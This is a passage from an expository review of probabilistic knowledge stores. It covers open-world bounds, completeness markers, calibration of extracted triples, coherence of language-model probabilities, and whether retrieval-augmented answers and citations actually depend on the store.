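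Ceylan and colleagues also tried their method on part of NELL. They asked whether the actor Pattinson had worked for the director Hardwicke, and whether he had worked for any director. Both statements are true, but both had probability 0 in the closed world. At λ = 0.3 they report upper bounds of 0.51 and 0.82. The second bound is correctly no lower than the first, because anyone who worked for Hardwicke worked for a director. But 0.51 is inconsistent with their own definition. The answer to the first question is yes only if three particular facts are all true, and at least one of them must be missing from the store, because the closed-world probability is 0. A missing fact has a probability of at most 0.3, so the upper bound can't exceed 0.3.

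### Questions that contain "not"

Bounds are easy to find for questions without a "not". Adding a fact can only make "yes" more likely, so a program gets the lower bound by setting every absent fact to 0 and the upper bound by setting every absent fact to λ. It doesn't have to list the absent facts. In the film example, every film without an entry for either person contributes the same factor, 0.91, so the program computes it once and raises it to the power of the number of such films. This is why the open-world calculation takes at most a constant factor longer than the closed-world one.

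The highest completion may be harder to find when the query contains a "not". Suppose the store holds nothing about whether two patients are allergic to penicillin, λ is 0.7, and a doctor asks whether exactly one of them is. Setting both probabilities to 0.7 gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while setting one to 0.7 and the other to 0 gives 0.7. The program therefore has to compare combinations of 0 and λ, and there are 2ⁿ of these for n absent facts.

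The difficulty arises when the same relation can make "yes" either more or less likely. The question "Is anyone on the ward taking penicillin without being allergic to it?" needs no search, because a higher chance of an allergy can only make "yes" less likely, and a higher chance of a prescription can only make it more likely. The program gets the upper bound by setting the probability of each absent allergy to 0 and of each absent prescription to λ.

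Other questions probably have no fast method. Ceylan and colleagues construct a question that an ordinary probabilistic database can answer in polynomial time, and prove that deciding whether its upper bound exceeds a given value is NP-complete in an open-world database. The question is specially constructed, but the result means that an open-world system can't be guaranteed to compute intervals quickly for every question an ordinary one answers quickly.

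### Why upper bounds drift towards 1

The upper bounds in the film example distinguish the Smiths from Thornton and Aniston partly because the store has only four films. If it had fifty, with no entries for any of these people in the other forty-six, both upper bounds at λ = 0.3 would be about 0.30, the limit set by the missing couple fact. The store would still contain the evidence about the Smiths, but that evidence would no longer visibly change the interval.

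The upper bound approaches 1 when no missing fact limits it. Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019) report in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* that this tends to happen in practice. The highest completion gives every missing fact its maximum probability at once. If the store has a table of scientists, everyone it has no information about gets a substantial chance of being a scientist, although fewer than 1% of people are.

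Their solution is to limit how common a relation can be. For a relation with N possible facts, whose probabilities are p₁ to p_N, a completion counts only if

(p₁ + … + p_N)/N ≤ m,

where m is a maximum average that the store's owner chooses, perhaps from census figures. They tried this on a store of 500 people with three relations: living in Los Angeles, living in Springfield and being a scientist. Each person had an entry in at most one of the three, so the closed-world probability that any scientist lived in either city was 0. The limits were 50% for Los Angeles, 0.5% for Springfield and 5% for scientists.

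| Question | Closed world | Upper bound, open world | Upper bound with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any scientist live in Los Angeles? | 0 | 1 − 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Does any scientist live in Springfield? | 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 0.96 |

The bound for Los Angeles hardly moves, which is correct, because if half of the 500 people lived there and 5% of them were scientists, the city would have about 12 scientists and "yes" would almost certainly be right. The Springfield result is less satisfactory. If residents and scientists were spread evenly over the 500 people, Springfield would have an average of only 0.125 scientists, and the probability of at least one would be about 0.12. The upper bound is 0.96 because it still comes from the most extreme completion, in which the few people likely to live in Springfield are also the people most likely to be scientists. With an interval from 0 to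 0.96, a system would abstain at any penalty of 1 or more, even though "no" is probably right.

Limits on a whole relation also do little to narrow the probability interval for one person. If at most 10% of 500 patients can be allergic to penicillin, their probabilities of being allergic can sum to as much as 50, so any single patient can still have the full λ. To narrow one patient's interval, the store needs information about that patient or a smaller group that includes them.

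The limits also make computation harder. A program must decide which absent facts should receive the limited total, and Friedman and Van den Broeck prove that a single limit can make an otherwise easy question NP-hard. They offer an approximation for questions that use no relation twice, with a limit on one relation. The program repeatedly adds the absent fact that raises the answer's probability most, until it reaches the limit. Each addition helps less as the store fills up, so by a classic theorem the program achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase.

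This gives a range for the upper bound. If the closed-world probability is 0 and the program reaches 0.5, the true upper bound lies between 0.5 and 0.79. If the program reaches 0.7, the top of the range is above 1, so the calculation shows only that the upper bound is at least 0.7.

### People and things the store has never heard of

Open-world databases of this kind still work with a fixed, finite list of people and things. They allow for an unrecorded role in *Ali* but not for a film missing from the list. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) treats the idea that only the individuals in the database exist as a separate assumption, called domain closure. For a store built from the web, domain closure is about as unrealistic as the closed-world assumption.

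Grohe and Lindner (2019), in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption*, allow infinitely many possible people, things and values. A constant λ then no longer works. If infinitely many independent facts each had a probability of 0.3, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them would be true, and no database can hold them all. Grohe and Lindner prove that a tuple-independent database with given probabilities exists if and only if the probabilities of all possible facts add up to a finite number, which is also the expected number of true facts. The probabilities of absent facts must therefore shrink fast enough along the list to keep the sum finite.

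A small example starts with a store that links letters to whole numbers: A to 1 (with probability 0.8), B to 1 (0.4), B to 2 (0.5) and C to 3 (0.9). It has no entry for the letter D. The example then gives every absent link to a number i the probability 2⁻ⁱ, so that the probabilities of each letter's absent links add up to at most 1. The probability that D has a link to at least one number rises from 0 to about 0.71. The probability that A has links to both 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If none of the new facts is true, every probability is the same as before.

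Such a completion gives a single probability instead of an interval, but someone has to choose the probabilities of the absent facts. The theorem ensures that these probabilities are coherent, but they may be unrealistic. In the example, the absent link from D to 1 gets a probability of 0.5, more than the 0.4 stored for the link from B to 1.

Grohe and Lindner suggest more realistic sources for some kinds of data. If a German man's first name is missing, for example, one could use a list of German names and their frequencies. Every string not on the list would get a small probability, which would be smaller for longer strings.

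A program can approximate answers from such a database to within any fixed error, such as 0.01. It lists possible facts until the total probability of the rest is small enough to ignore. Grohe and Lindner show that no program can guarantee a small relative error, even for a very simple question. The approximation is therefore good enough for most threshold decisions, but it can't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million possibility from a one-in-a-billion one.

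### Recording what is known about a gap

All these methods assign numbers to facts that nobody has examined. But often somebody knows something about a gap, and a store can record that knowledge without probabilities. The simplest device is a null, a mark in an empty field. A null under "date of death" could mean that the person is still alive, so there is no date to look for, or that they have died and nobody has entered the date.

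Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers edit, marks a missing fact differently from a false one. *Improve usability of snak type specifier*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers discuss problems, explains the markers. "No value" means, for example, that a person certainly had no children. "Unknown" means that a value exists but nobody knows what it is. If a hospital's store used these markers for allergies, "no value" would mean that the patient has none, and "unknown" that the patient reacts to something nobody has identified. An empty field would mean only that nobody had entered anything.

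The markers help only if editors use them correctly. In another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a contributor says "no value" makes no sense for a date of birth, since everybody was born at some time, and asks for an automatic check to catch editors who confuse the markers. Someone replies that "no value" might be right for fictional or religious figures. Editors also use "no value" very rarely. In 2023, Razniewski and colleagues reported about 20,600 such statements in Wikidata, which then had more than 100 million items.

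Even when a store has gaps, some questions have definite answers. Database researchers call an answer certain if it holds in every complete database that agrees with what the store records. If the store records only that a patient is on ward B or ward V, it is certain that the patient is on one of the two, but not which one. Certain answers require no estimates, so they are useful when nobody has good probabilities. The standard is very strict, since even a fact with a probability of 0.999 is not certain. If the store contains only positive facts, "no" is never a certain answer, because the missing fact could always be true.

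A completeness statement declares that one part of a store is complete, so a system can treat a fact missing from that part as false. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, an editor declares that the list of people Marie Curie advised is complete. A system can then say that she did not advise Louis de Broglie, who isn't on it. It still can't rule out an award missing from her list of awards, because that list hasn't been declared complete. When several lists are complete, a program can sometimes infer that an answer drawing on all of them is complete too. To be sure it had listed every Nobel Prize won by Curie's students, for example, it would need a complete list of her students and complete lists of their awards.

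In an open-world probabilistic database, a completeness statement sets λ to 0 for the facts it covers. At λ = 0.3, declaring Will Smith's list of films complete lowers the upper bound for the Smiths from about 0.21 to 0.20, while declaring the list of his partners complete lowers it to 0. An editor with time to check only one list should therefore check the partners. But that list omits Jada Pinkett Smith, so if the editor declared it complete without checking it, a system that trusted the declaration would give the wrong answer however large the penalty.

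Some lists can't be complete because nobody can say what belongs on them. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. A completeness statement has a clear meaning for the member states of the United Nations, but it would have one for hobbies only if the store used a narrower definition of "hobby".

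Counts can also reveal a gap. If a biography states that Curie received 37 awards and the store lists two, then 35 are missing, even if nobody knows which. Razniewski and colleagues describe a project that used text to find the number of children of 86,200 people in Wikidata. Wikidata had a complete list of children for only 2.65% of them. A closed-world system would wrongly deny the existence of a great many children. (Estimating the size of a gap when no source gives a count is a harder problem, which a later section covers.)

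People write few completeness statements, so many systems rely on a rule of thumb called the partial completeness assumption. If the store lists at least one value for a person and a relation, the system treats the list as complete. If the store lists none, the system assumes nothing. Razniewski and colleagues report that this rule is often correct, especially for relations with only one value, such as place of birth. But it can fail badly. Their sample store lists Curie only as a citizen of Poland, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A system using the rule would therefore deny that she was ever a French citizen.

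The same rule can help a program generate negative facts that are worth storing. One method in the survey compares a person with similar people. Many physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The store lists some awards for Hawking but not that one, so the method generates the statement that he did not win it. In a test with crowd workers, 81% of the method's negative statements were correct. A later version, which among other things gives more weight to recent comparisons, reached 91%. The website Wikinegata offers more than 600 million such statements on half a million Wikidata entities.

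At 81%, such a statement is reliable enough to justify answering "no" when the penalty is 4 and the threshold is 0.8, but not when the penalty is 9. A store that includes such a statement should give the corresponding positive fact a probability of about 0.19. If it records 0 instead, nobody can later distinguish the program's guess from the result of a conclusive test.

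## Where the stored probabilities come from and whether they are right

A probability of 0.19 suits the facts in the last example because crowd workers checked a sample of the negative statements and counted the errors. Few stored probabilities are so well founded. Most come from the program that extracted the fact. The third claim holds only if stored probabilities match actual frequencies and separate reliable facts from unreliable ones.

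### From a sentence to a triple

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a probabilistic store that Google built by extracting 1.6 billion triples from the web. Their companion paper, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, illustrates the extraction steps with a sentence that calls Tom Cruise an American film actor. To get (Tom Cruise, nationality, USA) from it, a program has to find the words that state the fact, link the name to the store's entry for the actor, and match the wording to one of the store's relations. The last step is difficult because the sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality".

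Any of these steps can fail, and only about 30% of the extracted triples were true. The companion paper traces the errors in a random sample of 25 false triples. In 44% of them, the program had picked out the wrong words, for example by taking part of an album's title for the artist. In another 44%, it had linked a name to the wrong entry, such as the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. In 20%, it had chosen the wrong relation, such as "editor" for a book's author. The shares add up to more than 100% because some triples had more than one error. Only one triple in the sample repeated a mistake from the web page itself. A reader could therefore have caught nearly all of these errors by opening the source page, if the store had kept the page's address.

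The program then merges what it found on different pages. The simplest method is a vote: if seven of ten extractions give the same birth date, that date gets a probability of 0.7. But a date that the program found only once gets a probability of 1 if no other extraction contradicts it. Only 56% of the triples that scored 1 under this method were true.

Counting pages also makes a mistake look well supported when one program repeats it on many pages, which is another case of dependence between facts. The companion paper counts each combination of a program and a page as one source, and triples with 1,000 sources were true only about 75% of the time. Agreement between different programs is better evidence than repetition by one program. Among triples with equally many sources, those that at least eight programs had found were on average 70% more accurate than those that only one had found.

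### Fitting scores to outcomes

Knowledge Vault's final probabilities come from a comparison with known answers. For each relation, Google trained a classifier that takes two numbers from each type of extraction program: its average score for the triple and the square root of the number of sources where it found the triple. Because of the square root, a hundred sources enter the calculation as 10, so much-repeated facts don't dominate it. The classifier's output s is still only a score. A method called Platt scaling turns it into a probability with the curve

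P(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)),

where a and b are the values that best fit a separate set of labelled triples. After this step, about 90% of the triples with a probability of 0.9 were true. The store had 271 million triples at or above that level.

The probability can also draw on evidence outside the pages from which a triple was extracted. From two sentences on separate pages, the programs extracted the triple that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with a confidence of only 0.14. But Freebase, a large knowledge graph that Google used as a reference, recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, and a model trained on Freebase had learned that birthplaces help to predict where people study. Combining this evidence with the extraction raised the probability to 0.61. The new figure is better, but a reader who opens the two pages will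 find support only for the 0.14. For readers to understand the 0.61, the store would have to show how much of it came from the pages and how much from patterns in Freebase's data about other people.

The calibration also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Google took them from Freebase and treated any list with at least one entry as complete. This partial completeness assumption fails for film casts, because Freebase often listed only about five actors per film. When human raters labelled a sample covering ten relations, the chance that the system ranked a random true triple above a random false one fell from 0.96 to 0.87. Dong and colleagues regard this as a modest drop. The system was tested only for ranking against the raters' labels, so we don't know whether the raters would have judged 90% of the triples at 0.9 to be true.

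The labels can also make a store look worse than it is. The companion paper examines 20 triples that its merging method gave a probability of 1 but that Freebase contradicted. Ten were correct, and eight were extraction errors.

The same method's low probabilities were much too low. It gave 70% of all triples a probability below 0.1, yet about 20% of these were true. It gave 10% of triples a probability above 0.9, and 94% of these were true. A store that discarded every triple below 0.1 would therefore have lost about 14 true facts per 100 triples, more than the roughly 9 that scored above 0.9. The main cause was the assumption that every question has a single right answer, which forces all the actors in a film to share a total probability of 1.

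### When a language model supplies the score

Language models can now do the work of Google's extraction programs and also score the results. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on extracting triples from 500 documents in which annotators had marked 17,284 facts. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, but only 53% of its checkable triples were correct, and it found 22% of the marked facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 31% and 15%. Stronger models exist, and some of the apparent errors may be true facts that the annotators missed.

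Linking names to Wikipedia entries increased the share of wrong triples. GPT-4.1-mini did the linking so that facts from different documents could share an entity. Of the checkable triples from Qwen3.5-27B, 58% were wrong within single documents and 67% were wrong after linking. For GPT-4.1's triples, the share rose from 69% to 76%.

The scores are important because there are so many errors. The table shows how often each score ranks a random wrong triple as more doubtful than a random correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

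| Score | Qwen3.5-27B's triples | GPT-4.1's triples |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the triple's words | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Check by a second model | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Classifier trained on labelled errors | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Trained classifier plus the second model's check | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The log-probability, which measures how likely the model was to write exactly those words, came last. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example that suggests why. A model may give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, then give them 0.20 and 0.40 after a harmless rewording of the prompt. Their combined probability is 0.60 both times, but the probability of either phrase alone is misleading. Even the 0.60 only measures how likely the model is to write one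 of these phrases. Comparison with known cases might show that a patient described in this way needs urgent care with probability 0.51.

In Dixon's experiments, probabilities derived from the model's language did better than the confidence that the model printed, which is the reverse of the order in the table. But Dixon grouped phrases with the same meaning and calibrated the result on separate cases, while the log-probability in the table had neither correction. The two results are compatible, and both support fitting a score to outcomes rather than using it unadjusted.

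A system can also use a score only to decide which triples need a closer look. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models extract triples, check them against the source and decide which ones to admit. When confidence in a triple falls below 0.7, three model-based agents vote on whether to keep it. One judges the entities, one the relation and one the supporting text. In one example, the system holds back a triple with a confidence of 0.62 that shortens "Minimum Bayes-Risk decoding" to "Minimum Bayes-Risk". The designers chose 0.7 to balance precision against the amount of computation. A cut-off chosen this way can be useful even if far fewer than 70% of the triples scored 0.7 are true, but the score then can't serve as the probability in the threshold rule. On a benchmark of scientific abstracts, the full admission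 process raised a combined measure of precision and coverage from 0.106 to 0.156, but this improvement doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

### When the model is also the source

A language model can also supply facts from its weights, without a document. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested whether models have sensible confidence in such facts. They tested 29 models with at most 12 billion weights on 7,731 facts covering 60 relations. Of the models, 21 were trained to predict the next word and 8 to fill in blanks. For each fact, they wrote one sentence per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran". They rescaled the likelihoods of these sentences to sum to 1 and took the highest value as the model's confidence.

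Most models were overconfident. Kissling and colleagues sorted the answers into 20 equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.19 for the largest Gemma 3 model and at least 0.40 for every model trained to fill in blanks.

Asking the question in five wordings and combining the confidences helped most. Suppose a model picks Afghanistan in three of the five, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The combined confidence is their sum divided by five, or 0.48, because each wording that yields another answer counts as zero. This method reduced the gap to 0.03 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.05 for the Gemma model. Using only the share of wordings that agreed, 0.6 in this example, worked much less well.

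These are the best calibration figures in this section for unaided models, but they come from an artificial setting in which the models chose from a list of answers. The small models were more overconfident when the list was short. A program that builds a store usually has no such list, and Kissling and colleagues warn that their error values are unlikely to carry over.

Free text is closer to actual use. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy for five models, all since superseded, on a set of biographies. The average gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.23 for individual claims and from 0.28 to 0.48 for whole sentences. The gap may be larger for sentences because a sentence is right only if every claim in it is. If so, that is a reason to store single triples.

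Better calibration doesn't always make a score more useful. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) developed a likelihood-based score that greatly improved calibration on factual statements in several languages. But in languages with few resources, neither their score nor any other they tested separated true statements from false ones well, which is also the weakness of a store that gives 0.6 to every fact.

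### How errors in single facts multiply

Suppose a store assigns a probability of 0.9 to facts that are true 70% of the time. If an answer needs three independent facts, the system calculates a probability of 0.9³, or 0.73, but the answer is right with probability 0.7³, or 0.34. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the system answers because it calculates an average gain of 0.46 points per question, but it actually loses an average of 0.31.

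The overestimate grows with the number of facts that must all be true. The stated probability is 1.3 times the true one for a single fact, 2.1 times for three and 4.5 times for six. Answers that need only one of several facts to be true are also affected. With three facts, the system calculates a 0.001 chance that all of them are false, when the true chance is 0.027.

Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 fixes these examples only if 70% is the right probability for the facts that a question uses. Suppose half of the facts stored at 0.9 are birthplaces, of which 90% are true, and half are employers, of which 50% are true. The average is still 70%, but a question that needs three facts about employers gets a corrected probability of 0.7³, or about 0.34, while the true figure is 0.5³, or about 0.13.

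Differences of this size are common. In Google's data, 44% of the relations had fewer than 30% of their extracted triples true, and 13% had more than 70% true. The store's owner therefore has to check calibration separately for each relation. That requires labelled examples, and half of Google's relations had at most 323 triples, labelled or not.

The third claim is therefore realistic for common relations, where an owner can check scores against many known answers. It has much weaker support for rare relations and for scores that a language model produces without such a check.

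### Probabilities that contradict each other

One kind of error can be detected without labelled examples. If a system gives 0.7 to "the patient is allergic" and 0.6 to "the patient is not allergic", at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two must sum to 1. Probabilities that obey such rules are called coherent.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in September on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, the question was what a medical study had concluded. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

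The researchers compared Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. Each pair of probabilities should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by an average of 0.064. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from its first word, "yes" or "no", and by 0.122 when it wrote the probability as a number. Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, but that accounts for only about 0.013 of its average error.

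Such gaps can change a decision. When one sentence might follow from another, Qwen's first-word probability was on average 0.11 for "it follows" and 0.42 for "it does not follow". Checking whether a passage supports a triple is much the same task, so a program would record 0.11 if it used the positive wording, but 0.58 if it used the negative wording and subtracted the result from 1. Only the second is high enough to answer at a penalty of 1. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation.

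Jev did worse when there were more than two possibilities. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. When asked about all three in a single question, it gave probabilities that always summed to 1 but differed from the separate answers by 0.09 on average. Someone building a store should therefore ask about competing values, such as two birth dates, in a single question.

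The test is small and uses only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's answers differed by 0.06 between two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "Y or Z", so part of the incoherence may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### Using an ontology to correct the scores

Soru proposes building rules of this kind into the store. In a Semantic Bayesian World Model, every triple carries a probability, so (person x001, likes, Ferrari) might have a probability of 0.3. RDF 1.2, a new version of the web's standard format for triples, allows probabilities to be attached to individual triples. An ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things and how they relate, limits which probabilities are allowed. If A implies B, A can't be more probable than B. For example, every cup is a container, so an object can't be more likely to be a cup than to be a container.

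Suppose a vision system gives 0.9 to "cup" and 0.6 to "container". Soru would repair this by projection, which means moving to the nearest pair of numbers that the ontology allows. If "nearest" has its usual least-squares meaning, the program looks for the x (cup) and y (container) that minimise

(x − 0.9)² + (y − 0.6)², with x no greater than y.

The original pair breaks the rule, so the nearest allowed pair lies on the boundary, where x = y. The sum is smallest halfway between the two scores, so both become 0.75.

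The repair lowers the total squared error whatever the object is, a justification that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If the object is a cup, both statements are true, and the error drops from 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 to 0.125. If it is a bowl, only "container" is true, and the error drops from 0.97 to 0.625. If it is not a container at all, both statements are false, and the error drops from 1.17 to 1.125.

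The new numbers can still be badly wrong. If only 40% of the objects that get these scores are cups, 0.75 is far too high, but checking the numbers against the rules of probability would not reveal the error, since 0.75 and 0.75 are as coherent as 0.4 and 0.5. The projected pair also implies, without support from either of the original scores, that the object can't be a bowl, because all of the probability for "container" now belongs to "cup".

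Splitting the difference also treats the two scores as equally reliable. If errors in the cup score should count four times as much, both scores would become 0.84. At a penalty of 3, the system should then answer "cup", whereas with a score of 0.75 it would gain nothing by answering. Choosing the weights requires comparing the scores with known cases, as calibration does.

The ontology may be wrong as well. In one of Soru's examples, a security camera records a person with a box at the gate late in the evening. The ontology declares couriers and burglars to be separate classes, so that the two explanations compete. The possibility that the person is both therefore has a probability of 0, which no later evidence can raise.

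Soru also wants to estimate probabilities that are missing from the store. If the store holds a probability of 0.33 that someone aged 18 to 20 has visited Ibiza, a program could use that and related figures to estimate the probability for ages 20 to 22, which does not appear in any document. Such an estimate may be reasonable, but unless the store labels it as an estimate, a reader will take it for a recorded fact.

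The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It proposes taking a store's initial probabilities from the log-probabilities of the model that extracts the triples. This type of score ranked last in the test by Lin and colleagues. Soru acknowledges that such numbers vary between models and wordings, and asks that every stored probability include a record of how it was calibrated and how reliable its source is. Existing stores could adopt this practice now, without the rest of the proposal.

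### Stores built from a model's own statements

*GPTKB Studio*, a tool that builds a store by querying a model, starts from one entity, such as San Francisco, and prompts the model for all the triples it can give about that entity. It then repeats the process for named entities in the replies, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second step merges names that appear to refer to the same thing. In a check of 61 merges, 78% were correct, and most of the errors merged names for related but different things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the Babylonian god Shamash.

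The resulting triples are primarily evidence about the model and only secondarily about the world. For example, GPT-6-Luna produced a triple that puts the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top. The triple is false, but it is still a correct and useful record of what the model holds. A probability stored with it would need a label to show whether it measures how likely the model is to hold the triple or how likely the triple is to be true.

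The measured accuracy of such triples depends partly on how they are checked. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a store of 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. In a sample of 1,000, 75.5% were true and 19.5% false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that people judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 true and 2% false for a later store of 38 million triples. That store also describes each entity, so a judge can tell which of several entities with the same name a triple is about. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that the share of triples an automatic judge rated true fell from 92.8% to 80% when it did not see these descriptions. Part of the apparent progress may therefore come from clearer triples instead of better knowledge.

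Gaps in such a store are even harder to interpret. Gemma 4 produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when asked in Spanish and only 51,200 when asked in English, so a single run can't capture everything it can state, which is why the tool's makers call the result a lower bound. But some gaps do reflect facts the model doesn't know. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined 100 cases in which the GPT-4.1 store named one person as another's spouse but lacked the reverse triple. When asked directly for the missing spouse, the model gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13% and a wrong name in the rest.

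## Whether the model's answer comes from the store

The fourth claim is that the answer comes from the store and not from the model's weights. Checking answers for accuracy can't show this, because the store and the weights usually contain the same facts. If both have Paris as the capital of France, a correct answer could have come from either. Researchers therefore change the store and see whether the answer changes too. They have disconnected the store, deleted facts from it and replaced true facts with false ones. Replacement is the most direct test, since a model that still gives the true answer must have got it from somewhere else.

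Whether the model's answer comes from the store depends on how the system connects the two, and there are three main ways to do this. The system can put facts from the store into the prompt and let the model write the answer. It can use the model only to translate between English and a formal language, and have a separate program, called an engine, compute the answer from the store. Or it can have the model look up facts in the store as it writes.

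### Facts in the prompt

Pasting facts into the prompt does not guarantee that the model's answer comes from them. The model computes each word from the prompt and the weights together, and no part of the system makes the prompt override the weights when they disagree. Asking for citations links each sentence to a passage, but doesn't show that the model used the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the answer depended on the passage. A model that already has the answer in its weights can find and cite a passage that agrees, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

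Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

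On two sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the altered passage for about one sentence in seven. It moved for 9% of sentences on a third set and 3% on a set with passages from the wider web. Further training with rewards for correct final answers didn't fix this, as three models trained that way from the same base stayed within five percentage points of these rates on every set.

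The test shows that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words, even when the passage with the real evidence is in the same prompt. But the planted words state part of the claim, so citing the altered passage is somewhat reasonable, and the test doesn't prove that the answer came from the weights.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other. The decision to cite relied heavily on an early step that matches a name in the question, such as Uganda, to the same name in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word itself was not among the most decisive factors. Multiplying the output of the responsible components by 1.2 restored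 more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. If citing can increase while the answers stay the same, the two processes are at least partly separate. The experiment covers only one model and short questions about single facts, but it gives a plausible reason why citations move so easily.

### Leaving the answer to an engine

The answer depends most on the store when the language model has no part in computing it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring disputes such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball. The store for this case holds 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. An engine builds 77 arguments from them, works out which arguments defeat which, and labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. If the engine can't derive a key conclusion either way, it labels that conclusion "absent".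 Fixed templates turn the labels and rules into English sentences, so the main display needs no language model.

Users can test which conclusions depend on an assumption or rule by switching it on or off. The tool previews the changes before users commit to them. For example, switching on an assumption about fairness changes the label of "the proceeds should be divided equally" from absent to undecided.

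One of the language model's two jobs in ABDA-NL is to propose a formal version of each new fact or rule that a user describes in plain English. A program checks that the proposal is well formed, and the user sees it both as a sentence and in formal notation. It takes effect only if the user accepts it. This step guards against mistranslations like the one by GPT-3 in which a date touched a blue object. ABDA-NL doesn't translate questions, since users pick a conclusion from a list. A system that did would need a similar confirmation step.

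The model also answers questions in a chat panel, using the engine's labels and a set of reference documents. The guarantee is weaker here. The server checks each quotation word for word against the passages it supplied, and withholds the answer if two drafts fail, but the text around the quotations can still misreport a label. Bowers and colleagues allow a language model into the service only if it reports every label correctly in repeated runs of a test suite. Passing is good evidence that the model is reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer matches the engine's labels.

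ABDA-NL has no probabilities, but a probabilistic database could replace its engine. In the film example, the lineage is certain to be the reason for the 0.28, because the engine calculated that number from it. This guarantee requires someone to put everything into formal statements first, and a single lawsuit took 38 rules. Such an engine also can't write a biography.

### A model that looks things up as it writes

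Looking facts up during writing is a compromise between these two designs. The best-documented examples are the limited memory language models that Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. These models are meant to keep language and general knowledge, such as the fact that people have birth dates, in their weights, and specific facts, such as Napoleon's birth date, in a database.

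GPT-4o first annotated a small set of passages by inserting a lookup before each fact, with an entity, a relation and a value. A smaller model, trained on these examples, then removed the lookups whose entity or relation it predicted least well. Many of these relied on later text, so a model writing from left to right would have had no basis for making them. A second small model, trained on the cleaned examples, annotated a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the annotated text, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, the returned value "August 15, 1769", and then the original words "August 15, 1769".

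The collected lookups form a database of 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities. It has 8.5 million different relation names because the annotator could word relations freely.

Next comes training. A language model normally learns by minimising a loss that penalises it for every token it predicts badly. Zhao and colleagues used

loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

but left the tokens of returned values out of the sum. The model therefore pays no penalty for failing to predict "August 15, 1769" inside the lookup. It does pay for mispredicting the same words immediately afterwards, but by then the value is in view, and copying it is easier than memorising it.

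While writing, the finished model can produce a special marker followed by an entity and a relation. A program converts this query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the stored triples, and finds the closest match. The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists that are unrelated. If the best match scores at least 0.6, the program inserts that triple's value and the model continues writing. Otherwise the program returns "unknown".

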